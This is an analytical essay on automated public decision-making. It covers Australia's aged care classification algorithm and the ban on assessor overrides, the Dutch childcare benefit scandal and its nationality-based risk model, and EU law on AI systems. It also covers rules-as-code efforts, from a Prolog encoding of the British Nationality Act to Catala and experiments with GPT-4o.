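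Suppose a woman has two compounding factors, and the program treats them as significant if their weights add up to more than 0.6. Her factors count as significant if the weights are 0.3 and 0.4, but not if they are 0.2 and 0.3. (These numbers are invented.) Either set of weights is compatible with the definition, so she can't tell from its wording whether her factors will count.

The tool is deterministic, but less purely rule-based than the auditor's description suggests. The department says it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments, so the weights presumably come from statistics rather than from a reading of the Act. An engineer could prove that the program calculates the equation correctly, but not that a total above the cut-off really means "significantly higher care needs", because that depends on facts about older people's lives.

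### A place in the queue

The priority rule is much simpler. The Federal Register of Legislation (2025) carries the September 2025 text of the Rules, which awards points:

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Needs urgent access to ongoing home support | 2 |
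| Has waited more than six months and lives in a small rural town or remote area | 1 |

Five or more points put a person in the urgent category, four in high, two or three in medium, and one or none in standard. The government has since changed the priority rules, but the example still shows the method.

A man with dementia who lives alone in Sydney gets two points, which makes his priority medium. After seven months his priority is still medium, because people get a point for waiting only if they live outside the cities and larger towns. If the assessor records that he needs care urgently, his score rises to four points and his priority to high. Under the 2025 draft, the target wait for high priority was a quarter of the target for medium, so a target of eight months would have fallen to two months.

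His daughter could check this by hand, see that the answer about urgency made the difference, and dispute that answer. She could not do the same for his funding class without the equations.

### The override that assessors may not use

On 31 October 2025, the day before the scheme began, the department prepared to tell assessment organisations about a change to the manual. Assessors could still override the algorithm to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but they had to accept its classification for ongoing home support. The same limit applied to assessments of First Nations people, for whom the department suggested culturally appropriate tests within the tool.

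The software would still let assessors override the algorithm's result and would prompt them for a reason. The department planned to monitor how often assessors did this and to raise improper use with their employers when managing the employers' contracts. It said it had clear legal guidance that the Rules did not allow any class other than the algorithm's.

If the law defines the correct class as the one the criteria produce, a correctly calculated class can't be legally wrong, however badly it fits the person. An assessor who sees a result of class 3 but believes that a man needs class 5 may have found a fault in the specification. The proof that the software follows the specification would still hold, and the man would still get the class 3 budget.

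The department later added a way to edit completed assessments. An expert quoted in Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* criticised this as inefficient. Editing lets assessors correct mistakes, but because they can change the answers and not the result, they also have a reason to adjust the answers until the result looks right. Colorado's caseworkers did this when they entered fictitious facts to get round bad rules. Doing the same here would make the tool's records less reliable.

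Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has blamed assessors for inappropriate results. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that the department had "missed the point". A deterministic program's result depends only on its inputs and its rules, so the department can't attribute a bad result to the inputs without first checking the rules.

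### Opaque because the rules were unpublished

In October 2025 a departmental official assessed the algorithm against a recommendation of the Robodebt Royal Commission and wrote in an email that independent experts could examine it because it was "not a black box model". A year later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it.

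They were describing different things. The official meant that the equations are simple enough for an expert to follow, unlike a large neural network. The Ombudsman was concerned with what people outside the department could find out. Simple equations don't help an older person who can't see them, and Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that, despite requests, the department had not released the technical specifications or said who designed the classification logic.

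The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but considered it uncertain whether specialists outside the department could use the information to reproduce the tool's results. The rules are public in a useful sense if a statistician can work from a completed assessment and the published material and arrive at the same class as the tool. A statistician who has to guess a weight can't tell a programming error from an intended result.

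Even while the equations stay secret, a proof of procedural regularity, as Kroll and colleagues recommend, could give some support to the department's claim that it treats people consistently. But it would not show a woman which answer had kept her out of the higher class, which she would need to know to challenge the decision.

### What the Ombudsman found and what the trials tested

The Ombudsman published his report on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that public information did not adequately explain how answers become results. He also found that the department had not complied with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations, one on explaining and reviewing automated decisions and the other on having a body to audit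 them.

He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. His report therefore can't show that the tool underestimates people's needs, and his criticisms would apply even if the tool put everyone in the right class.

The department said in its defence that money for aged care is limited and a standard method shares it consistently and fairly. It also cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

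The internal papers strengthen his reply. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data from the three-month trial in 2023, which produced 22,002 assessments. It checked whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would at first run alongside funding decisions. It did not review the modelling, and it considered removing the human decision-maker outside its scope. The firm said a period without direct effects on funding would be prudent, and urged the department not to rely on its opinion alone.

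Some of the trial data were sparse. The Geriatric Depression Scale and two incontinence scales each had results from fewer than 3 per cent of participants (at most about 660 people), probably because the others did not meet the criteria for taking them. Few people took the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors that the tests were important.

Aged Care Guide reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, the department never trialled the algorithm itself before the rollout. This is compatible with the 22,000 trials of the questions, because collecting answers to build an equation doesn't test whether its results match what experienced clinicians would decide for new people. The 200,000 later assessments could be better evidence. If assessors overrode some of those results, their reasons would show where clinicians and the algorithm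 disagreed, and the department could publish the counts.

Another criticism is that the error rates of the tool's 11 clinically validated tests compound when assessors use them together, according to Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*. If each test were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right in 0.95¹¹, or 57 per cent, of assessments. That figure overstates the problem, because assessors use only the tests a person needs and many errors would not change the class. But even with four tests the figure is 81 per cent, so validating each test separately doesn't validate the combination.

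### Complaints, reviews and the Senate

MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, said in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that the tool had drawn hundreds of complaints and concerns by April 2026. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists long waits, higher prices and flaws in the tool among several features of the scheme that are often "accelerating decline", so the decline can't be attributed to the tool alone.

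Aged Care Guide gives these outcomes for requests to review a decision:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers affirmed or changed 224 decisions, and changed 59 per cent of them. People with doubtful results are more likely to ask for a review, so this figure is not the tool's error rate. The 215 withdrawals are hard to interpret without the reasons for them. Some people may have obtained a new assessment, and others may have given up.

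The opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override. HelloCare (2026) reports that the bill would let assessors change results they judged inaccurate, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment. According to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. In a November 2026 interim report, a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation to allow overrides, according to Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

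The Ombudsman had recommended letting delegates substitute their own decision whenever a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The government plans a narrower review route, limited to exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. A woman placed one class too low could lose A$7,731 a year and might well meet the Ombudsman's test, but her circumstances may not be exceptional enough for the government's route.

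The government is reasonably concerned about a broad override. If assessors can raise a class freely, two people with the same needs may get different budgets because different assessors visited them. Because the total budget is limited, each increase also leaves less for people still waiting. These are reasons to control overrides rather than forbid them. The department could require written reasons, audit a sample and publish how often assessors raise or lower each class. The software already asks for a reason, and frequent overrides of the same kind would show the department which part of the equation to correct.

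### Proposed rules for all agencies

On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, which would apply across the federal government. Wright (2026) reports in *No more Robodebt* that the bill is meant to carry out the two recommendations that the Ombudsman later found unmet in aged care. The government has not legislated for either, but it has issued drafting guidance on automated decisions.

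The Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises that an Act should normally treat an automated decision as made by a nominated person, such as a minister or the head of a department. It adds in its 2025 guidance that parliamentary committees generally expect the Act to identify which decisions a computer may make. This advice is sensible, but the jobseeker scheme already had a nominated person. In *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (2026), the policy paper behind her bill, Chaney calls for binding rules for every department and agency.

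A government bill discussed in iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* covers "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Former human rights commissioner Ed Santow warns that it would let a minister automate decisions that normally depend on human judgement. He is particularly worried about the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), where he expects automated decisions to become harder to review. The jobseeker cancellations were unlawful because nobody had weighed the person's circumstances. A law that let a program weigh those circumstances might remove that legal objection without improving the decisions.

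The drafting guidance calls it good practice to require agencies to tell people that an automated system decided their case. This lets people know what to ask about, but it does not explain the result. Kate Chaney MP's bill would create a public register of automated systems, overseen by the Ombudsman, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). At least 23 agencies use automated decisions, and only four explicitly disclosed this on their websites. A register entry for the IAT would help claimants only if it included the weights and cut-offs as well as a general description.

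**Override and review.** Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require human oversight and a power of override for high-risk decisions, and would give people a fast right to review. Under the government's guidance, laws on automated decisions should include safeguards, and agencies should consider whether to leave some functions, such as reviewing earlier decisions, unautomated. The bill's effect would depend heavily on which decisions count as high-risk. Decisions about home care funding surely should, since a wrong classification can leave someone without help they need to live safely.

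Chaney accepts that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than people alone, and can free staff for complicated cases. Her bill would not require agencies to prove their software correct. For the IAT, the override would matter more than such a proof, because the main complaint is about results the program may have calculated as intended.

### The four questions

**Was the coded rule the law?** It largely was, because the Rules make the algorithm's criteria binding. The legal basis is weakest for the regression equations. If the Rules require only that someone's compounding factors be significant, a delegate could argue that the Act lets them judge this without the equation. The department evidently took the opposite view. The Ombudsman also accepted that assessors have no authority to replace the result. He called the tool's administration unreasonable, whereas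 he had found the jobseeker cancellations unlawful.

The code may follow the rule exactly, but until October 2026 nobody outside the department could have checked the third layer. A conformance proof could rule out a programming mistake, and people could then focus on whether the weights are right. The proof would be especially useful if the department published it with the equations.

The input facts should be better than Robodebt's because an assessor interviews each person, while Robodebt relied on yearly totals from employers. The facts still depend on what the person says and which tests the assessor chooses.

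**Could the person contest the result, and did anyone answer for it?** An older person has 28 days after receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. Before the October release, they had to ask without knowing how the third layer had treated their answers. The Ombudsman made his findings against the department, which "noted" his recommendation to let delegates substitute a different decision and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases.

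## The Dutch childcare benefit scandal: rigid rules beside a learned risk score

The Dutch tax authority used a much less transparent program than Australia's aged care tool. From 2013 to 2019, a risk model that learned from past cases flagged childcare benefit claims that were likely to contain errors, and its weights kept changing. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. However, staff rather than the model calculated the parents' debts, using a fixed one-line rule.

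### All or nothing

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what a registered childcare provider charges, and the parents pay the rest. The tax authority's benefits office pays a provisional amount first and may check the claim later. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, counted about 583,000 households that received the benefit.

*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter to parliament, describes how staff handled these checks until October 2019. If some information was missing, or a parent had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid, staff could treat the whole claim as unjustified. They then stopped the benefit, reclaimed it, or both.

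Suppose a provider charges a mother €12,000 for the year and the benefit covers 90 per cent, or €10,800. She should add €1,200 of her own but manages only €900, so the provider receives €11,700. (The figures are invented.) Write c for the charge, p for the amount paid and r for the share that the benefit covers, with p no greater than c. Two rules are possible:

- Strict rule: the benefit is r × c if p = c, and otherwise 0.
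- Proportional rule: the benefit is r × p.

She repays €10,800 under the strict rule, and would owe the same if she had been one euro short. Under the proportional rule, she is entitled to 0.9 × €11,700 = €10,530 and repays €270, one-fortieth as much.

Both rules are deterministic, and an engineer could prove that a program implements either one. An engineer could also test both rules against a broader requirement, that nobody repays more than they left unpaid. The proportional rule always meets this requirement because r is less than 1, while the strict rule fails it when the shortfall is one euro. But that failure would have mattered only if officials or judges had thought the law contained such a requirement.

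For years, the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, held that a parent who could not show that she had paid all her costs had no right to any benefit, and that the office had to reclaim the full amount. On 23 October 2019 it abandoned this reading without waiting for new legislation. The office could now award benefit in proportion to the costs a parent could show she had paid, and reduce a reclaim that had disproportionate consequences. A 2024 parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), concluded that all three branches of the state, including the courts, had failed, according to BTW Media.

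The office also refused personal payment plans to parents it considered guilty of intent or gross negligence. It often applied that label with too little evidence, or too quickly once the debt exceeded a certain amount. Some parents fell below the subsistence level as a result. Officials sometimes inferred intent from the size of a debt that the strict rule had inflated, much as Michigan's MiDAS inferred it from a failure to respond.

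### How the risk model chose people

Every month, before the office paid out, the model scored claims by their risk of error. It never decided whether anyone was entitled to benefit. Analysts and enforcement staff chose the indicators it could use, and training on examples of correct and incorrect claims determined which indicators and cut-offs best predicted an error. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims by hand as they had time for, and held back payment until they had finished.

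The model weighed indicators in combination. For example, it linked the number of residents registered at an address to the number of children, because two residents could be a single parent with a child, which is normal for a childcare claim, or two adults without children, which would be unusual.

The first training examples, in 2013, came from the forerunner of a register of fraud signals. Later examples came from manual checks, including repeated checks of people on a watch list. Staff applied the strict rule in these checks, so the mother who was €300 short would presumably have become an example of an incorrect claim. The model was therefore probably learning, in part, to predict who would break a rule that the Council of State later rejected.

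The Ministerie van Financiën's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* compares the people whom staff checked after the model selected them with everyone who received childcare benefit, using data from 2015 to 2019:

| | Selected and checked | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

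People without Dutch nationality made up 21 per cent of the selected group but only 4 per cent of recipients, so they were about six times as likely to be selected as Dutch citizens: (21 ÷ 4) ÷ (79 ÷ 96) ≈ 6.4. Nationality does not account for all of this gap, because the groups also differed in other ways. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) states that nationality alone could never lead to selection. According to the ministry's analysis, people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest reclaims. That may explain some of the income gap, but it does not justify using nationality.

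The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The tax authority should also have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes racial profiling as part of the model's design.

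### Who was checked and how much they lost

Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 parents can show the effects of the score and the rule separately. In each group, 100 parents have the same €300 shortfall as the mother above. If the office checks 60 parents in the first group and 10 in the second, roughly the sixfold difference in the Dutch data, it finds six shortfalls in the first group and one in the second.

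| Total reclaimed | Group checked more | Group checked less |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | €64,800 | €10,800 |
| Proportional rule | €1,620 | €270 |

The unequal checks make the first group's losses six times as large as the second group's under either rule. The strict rule makes both groups' losses 40 times as large as they would be under the other rule. Replacing the model with a lottery would have spread the debts more fairly, but each parent the office caught with a shortfall would still have owed €10,800.

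The table leaves out some of the model's harm. Parents with high scores waited longer for their money, and selecting people partly by nationality is discrimination even if the check finds nothing. Officials also used the scores more widely than they first admitted. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that the model had played no part in the work of a special anti-fraud team, which typically investigated a childcare provider and then had its customers' claims checked. Four months later the ministry corrected this, acknowledging that staff had added risk scores to the assessments that helped decide whether to open such investigations.

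It remains unclear how many victims the model selected. From 2014 to 2019, staff checked about 26,000 childcare claims that the model had selected, while the government had recognised 43,753 victims by the end of 2025. On those figures, nearly 18,000 victims must have come to the office's attention in another way or in another year. However, NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites a report by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not really victims. If so, the 26,000 checks could in principle include all the remaining victims.

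### Reconstructing the decisions

When parliament asked to see the model, the Ministerie van Financiën (2021) replied that it could not simply convert the software into readable documents. It also could not say how much any one indicator had added to a score, because the weights changed from month to month and depended on each other. A claimant's chance of selection also depended on everyone else's scores. Even with the full list of indicators, a Dutch parent could not have worked out how any one of them affected their chance of selection, whereas an Australian can work out by hand how dementia or living alone affects their place in the home care queue.

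Poor records made this worse. The ministry found no usable data for 2013 and could not recover the indicator scores for 2014. If the office had saved each month's model and data, an engineer could probably have reproduced the scores. That would have made the selection traceable, although the explanation would still have been a set of correlations.

Most of the reconstruction work, though, has concerned decisions made by people. After Robodebt, one test identified the debts to refund. The Dutch recovery office has instead decided the cases of nearly 70,000 parents after individual reviews, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministry answers to the lower house of parliament. A quick first test missed 14,805 parents whom the full review later recognised as victims. Files can exceed 1,000 pages, and the average time to prepare one fell from 91 days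 in 2025 to 45 days in 2026. Judges set the office 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it missed 14,083.

The recovery had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. Recognised victims received about €40,400 on average after a full review, and about 60 per cent got the minimum of €30,000. The government will not reclaim money from parents it compensated by mistake, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about these payments, which delayed help for actual victims.

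About 19,000 parents had applied for additional damages by March 2026, and only 3,300 had received a settlement or decision. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. One foundation that handles these claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675, as Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports.

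The state may also owe money to the victims' children. *Rechter oordeelt* (Van Arendonk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a court in The Hague held that the state had acted unlawfully towards one victim's children and could have foreseen the harm. On 3 December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government questions about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

### Where European law draws the line

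The EU's AI Act would treat the scandal's rigid rules and its learned risk score differently. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) quotes part of the Act's definition of an AI system, which is that it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Dutch model inferred its weights from examples, so it would very probably qualify. The Act also classes AI that authorities use to assess entitlement to public benefits as high-risk, which brings duties such as record-keeping and human oversight.

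Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to execute operations automatically". A program that applied the strict rule would fall outside the Act, as would Robodebt's division. The Act would therefore have regulated the risk score used to choose whom to check, but not the rule that turned €270 into €10,800.

The recital's stated aim is to separate AI from simpler traditional software, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). This is reasonable because a law covering every fixed calculation would reach payroll programs and spreadsheets. People can also read a written rule before anyone uses it, whereas a learned model may pick up a pattern nobody intended. And other laws already govern official decisions, however an agency makes them.

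The exclusion is hard to apply. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) gives no exhaustive list of AI systems. Its examples of excluded software include databases, simple averages used for forecasting and chess programs that only search through possible moves, according to Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025). But Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* explains that systems that reason from rules and facts encoded by people can still count as AI. The same benefit rules could therefore fall outside the Act if an agency encodes them as if-then statements, but perhaps within it if a program draws logical inferences from them. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no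 obvious logic behind the examples and argues that they magnify contradictions already in recital 12.

The larger objection is that the harm in these cases did not depend on whether a program learned. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system are not binding, and the Commission expects to update them, according to *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, but it did not propose changing the definition.

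Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to both kinds of program. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A statute can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. The article would probably cover an automatic debt like Robodebt's. It does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, and Dutch staff made every decision about entitlement, so it would not have helped most parents against the strict rule.

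But it may apply to the selection. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The Dutch state's lawyer has since advised that automated risk selection is probably covered too, according to a document published by 1848.nl, a site that monitors parliament. The ministry asked the data protection authority for its view.

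Administrative law covers everything else, including decisions that officials make by hand. Dutch authorities must prepare decisions carefully, give reasons and avoid disproportionate consequences, and people can object and then appeal to a court. These safeguards existed throughout the scandal, but they failed because the office did not explain its decisions and the highest court believed that the benefits legislation did not allow proportionality to be considered.

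### The four questions

The strict rule in the code was the law as the Council of State interpreted it until October 2019. A specification written from the court's judgments would have required the €10,800 debt until that month, then forbidden it. The use of nationality, however, was unlawful.

The second question, whether the code followed the rule, hardly applies to the learned model, because nobody had written a rule for its scores. If analysts had removed the nationality indicator, an engineer could have proved that the model no longer used it as an input. The model could still have used the age of a person's citizen service number, which indicated how long they had lived in the Netherlands. To prove that people were treated fairly, the engineer would have needed a definition of fairness and data on who was selected.

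**Were the input facts true?** The facts were often incomplete, and officials treated missing evidence as proof that a parent had no right to the benefit. The mother's €300 shortfall, by contrast, would have been accurate, but acting on it would still have been ruinous.

Parents could appeal, but they often did not know what to dispute. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the tax authority consistently refused to clarify its decisions, even when parents asked which evidence was missing. The cabinet resigned, and the data protection authority fined the finance minister's office, so the public paid both the fine and the compensation.

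## Writing law as code: what the experiments found

Colorado's programmers coded more than 900 wrong rules where the public could not see them. One remedy is to write the statute as a program that follows the legal text closely enough for a lawyer to compare the two. A government could then publish the code with the law, test it on imaginary claimants before using it on real ones, and give every agency the same version. This is the strongest argument for formal methods in public administration, and it depends on people or AI models translating the law correctly. Researchers have been trying to translate law into code since at least 1983.

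### The British Nationality Act as a program

In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the resulting program. It has about 500 rules in the style of Prolog, a programming language built on facts and if-then rules. To find out whether someone is a citizen, the program looks for a rule that would make them one and works backwards through its conditions, asking the user for any missing facts. It can then list the rules and facts it used.

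The work exposed gaps in the Act. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise, but the team noticed that the Act makes no provision for parents who are identified later and turn out not to qualify. On a strict reading, the baby also becomes a citizen at birth. Since an abandoned baby's date of birth may be unknown, the team used the day the baby was found.

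The same provision could have caused a serious error. Prolog normally treats a statement as false if the program can't show that it is true. If nobody knows who a baby's parents are, the program can't show that either parent qualifies, so it would treat both as unqualified and refuse citizenship. The Act requires the opposite. The team avoided the problem by having the program ask the user about the parents' status, and only once somebody had identified both of them. Tennessee's eligibility system made a similar mistake when it treated a missing indicator as a "no".

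For vague terms like "good character", the program gives a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character." The Act also lets a minister extend a twelve-month period to six years in special circumstances. The team wrote two rules for this, one for the ordinary case and one that applies only if the minister has extended the period.

Legal critics argued that the approach was misconceived because a program built from written rules alone treats law as mechanical, whereas courts read the same words in different ways and recognise exceptions that no statute states. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010), Leith, an early critic, looks back on such programs as a failure and thinks the idea of turning legal expertise into a commodity still tempts "the unwary".

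Sergot and colleagues claimed less than this criticism assumes. They aimed to apply written rules to individual cases, which they distinguished from simulating legal reasoning, and they chose an Act that had no case law yet. The encoded rules in a benefits program are its axioms, and Sergot and colleagues conceded that although a mathematician can derive theorems rigorously from axioms, there is "no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves".

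### What the rules-as-code movement promised

The idea returned in the late 2010s as "rules as code", a name coined by New Zealand officials. Mohun and Roberts (2020), in *Cracking the Code*, a working paper for the OECD, propose that governments issue an official machine-readable version of some rules alongside the ordinary text. Each agency and business that needs the rules in its software now translates them separately. One official version could reduce the gap between a policy and its delivery, and officials could simulate a proposed rule before it takes effect. Mohun and Roberts also expect faster services and more consistent decisions.

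They acknowledge that the approach had been tested very little, and they knew of no government that used it on a large scale. No one had settled what legal status the code would have or how people would find and correct errors in it. Legal status matters to claimants because, if the Act and its official code give different answers and both have legal force, a claimant can't tell which one to rely on. The Conversation's *Rules as code will let computers apply laws and regulations* (2020) adds that anyone who codes a rule must also code an interpretation of it. An official version would therefore fix one reading of the law before any court had considered it.

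### Catala: a general rule and its exceptions

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) write in *Catala* that large organisations never took up logic programming for their legal software. They designed a language, also called Catala, around the way drafters write statutes. A statute usually states a general rule first and adds exceptions later, sometimes pages later. Programmers often test the special cases first, so they have to rearrange the law, and a lawyer can no longer follow the result. In Catala, each paragraph of law stands directly above its code, in the original order.

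Take an invented benefit with three lines:

1. A parent receives $100 a month.
2. A parent whose monthly income is above $2,000 receives nothing.
3. A parent of a disabled child receives $150 a month.

In slightly simplified Catala, this becomes:

```
definition amount equals $100

exception definition amount
  under condition income > $2,000
  consequence equals $0

exception definition amount
  under condition has_disabled_child
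  consequence equals $150
```

To find the amount, the program checks every exception. If none applies, it uses the general rule. If exactly one applies, it uses that one. If two apply and nothing ranks them, it stops and reports a conflict.

| Monthly income | Disabled child | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | no | $100 |
| $2,500 | no | $0 |
| $1,500 | yes | $150 |
| $2,500 | yes | conflict |

The fourth family shows that the law is ambiguous. Line 3 may be an exception to the income limit, which gives $150, or the limit may apply to everyone, which gives nothing. Catala lets the author rank the exceptions either way, but somebody has to choose the ranking. In an ordinary program, the order of the if-then tests determines the result without anyone noticing. The family gets nothing if the programmer tests income first, and $150 if the programmer tests for the child first. Neither version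 produces an error message, and an engineer could prove that either one meets a specification with the tests in the same order.

A lawyer and a programmer write Catala together. Merigoux and colleagues had found that in a French administration, lawyers wrote a description of the law and programmers coded from it, often without looking at the statute again. The programmers spent hours on the phone asking what the description meant. Working as a pair is slower at first. The team needed four two-hour sessions to encode about 15 per cent of one difficult section of American tax law, and had to settle details such as whether "2 years" means 730 days.

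The team also proved that the most delicate step in turning Catala into executable code preserves its meaning. The proof took one person about a month. The theorem they would normally have proved turned out to be false for their design, so they proved a different version. The working software does not run the proved code, so the team compares the two by eye, at about 100 lines each. These checks cover only the step from Catala to executable code, and the translation from statute to Catala still depends on the lawyer.

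To test how well lawyers could check that step, the team ran a two-hour session with 18 law students in Paris who had never programmed. They planted an error in the code by reversing a comparison, so that "at most" became "at least". By the end, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but only two of those seven spotted the error.

Merigoux and colleagues found this encouraging after such a short course, and it does suggest that lawyers can read the language. The students were also French and the law was American, so a specialist would probably do better. But five people approved a reversed comparison, an error that in an income test would give benefits to the rich and deny them to the poor. An agency that relied on lawyers' review would need several reviewers and test cases.

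### What French benefits revealed

Merigoux and colleagues then encoded the whole calculation of French family benefits, which is defined in 27 articles of the social security code and several executive orders. They compared their program with the state's online simulator on test cases and found no differences. Only when they read the simulator's source code did they find that it left out a provision exempting one-child families in the overseas territories from an income limit. The maintainers then corrected the simulator.

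Both teams had started from the same law, and the test households did not include the family that exposed the omission. A proof tool that compared the two programs for every possible household could have found that family automatically.

Housing benefits, which go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year, were harder. The main government program dates from about 1997 and is public, but Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, judged its code unreadable, and a newer program was secret. They therefore wrote their own from 106 pages of legislation and regulations. It came to 7,000 lines and took 50 hours of joint work by a lawyer and a programmer, plus 120 hours of legal research and other programming.

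The law contained errors. One order gave a figure as €459 instead of €59.47, and another lacked a table of parameters. The government corrected both in July 2022 after the team reported them. Until then, a program that followed the published text exactly would have used a figure nearly eight times the correct one, and a conformance proof would have certified the program.

Programmers had also made choices that nobody treated as policy. The online form asked pregnant claimants for the date of conception, which is medical information, probably because this made the calculation easier. It also simplified questions about family circumstances in a way that could confuse people. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, an article on the same research, groups such choices into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization".

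The software also influenced the law. The team interviewed ten officials and learned that the ministry rewrote regulations when the benefits agency said it could not implement them. The ministries that supervised the agency had no access to its source code and lacked the expertise to inspect it. The improvement targets they set for the agency were ones the agency had chosen itself.

### AI models as translators

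One and a half to two months of one person's work is a small effort for an €18 billion programme, but a government has thousands of rules to encode, so researchers have asked whether AI models can do the work. Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports four experiments that researchers at Georgetown University ran between June 2024 and February 2025. The experiments covered food stamp and Medicaid rules from seven American states and mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

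In the first experiment, two reviewers who were not experts in the states' policies scored the models' answers out of five. Answers averaged 2.0 for completeness when the question asked for all of a programme's conditions at once, and 3.1 when it asked about a single condition. In a later experiment, GPT-4o filled in a prepared list of rules for each state. It got none of the income and asset limits right from memory, but all of the citizenship and work requirements, which vary less between states. Giving it official policy documents largely fixed the errors in the limits, as the Digital Benefits Network explains.

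Finally, the researchers asked GPT-4o for working eligibility code. Detailed instructions produced partly correct code, while a short prompt produced incorrect code that ran unreliably. They also had the model summarise the policy, turn the summary into plain-language logic and turn the logic into code. That code did not run.

These models are now old, and their successors program far better. The zero on income limits is partly a separate problem, because the limits change regularly and even an excellent programmer needs the current figures.

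Errors that don't stop a program from running are more dangerous than errors that do. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyses four short rules that a model from January 2024 translated into code. Only one translation was functionally correct, while the other three ran and looked plausible but were wrong. In one of these, the model measured distance with a function that ignores altitude, so a point 400 kilometres overhead counts as zero metres away. By contrast, in an earlier warm-up exercise the model used a function it had invented, and the error was easy to catch because the code would not run.

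*Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8 per cent of its code followed Catala's grammar. The reversed comparison that five law students approved also followed the grammar, so code can do so and still misstate the law. The paper also treats a model's translation as partly random, so a second attempt may produce a different program. An agency would have to choose one version, check it and keep it.

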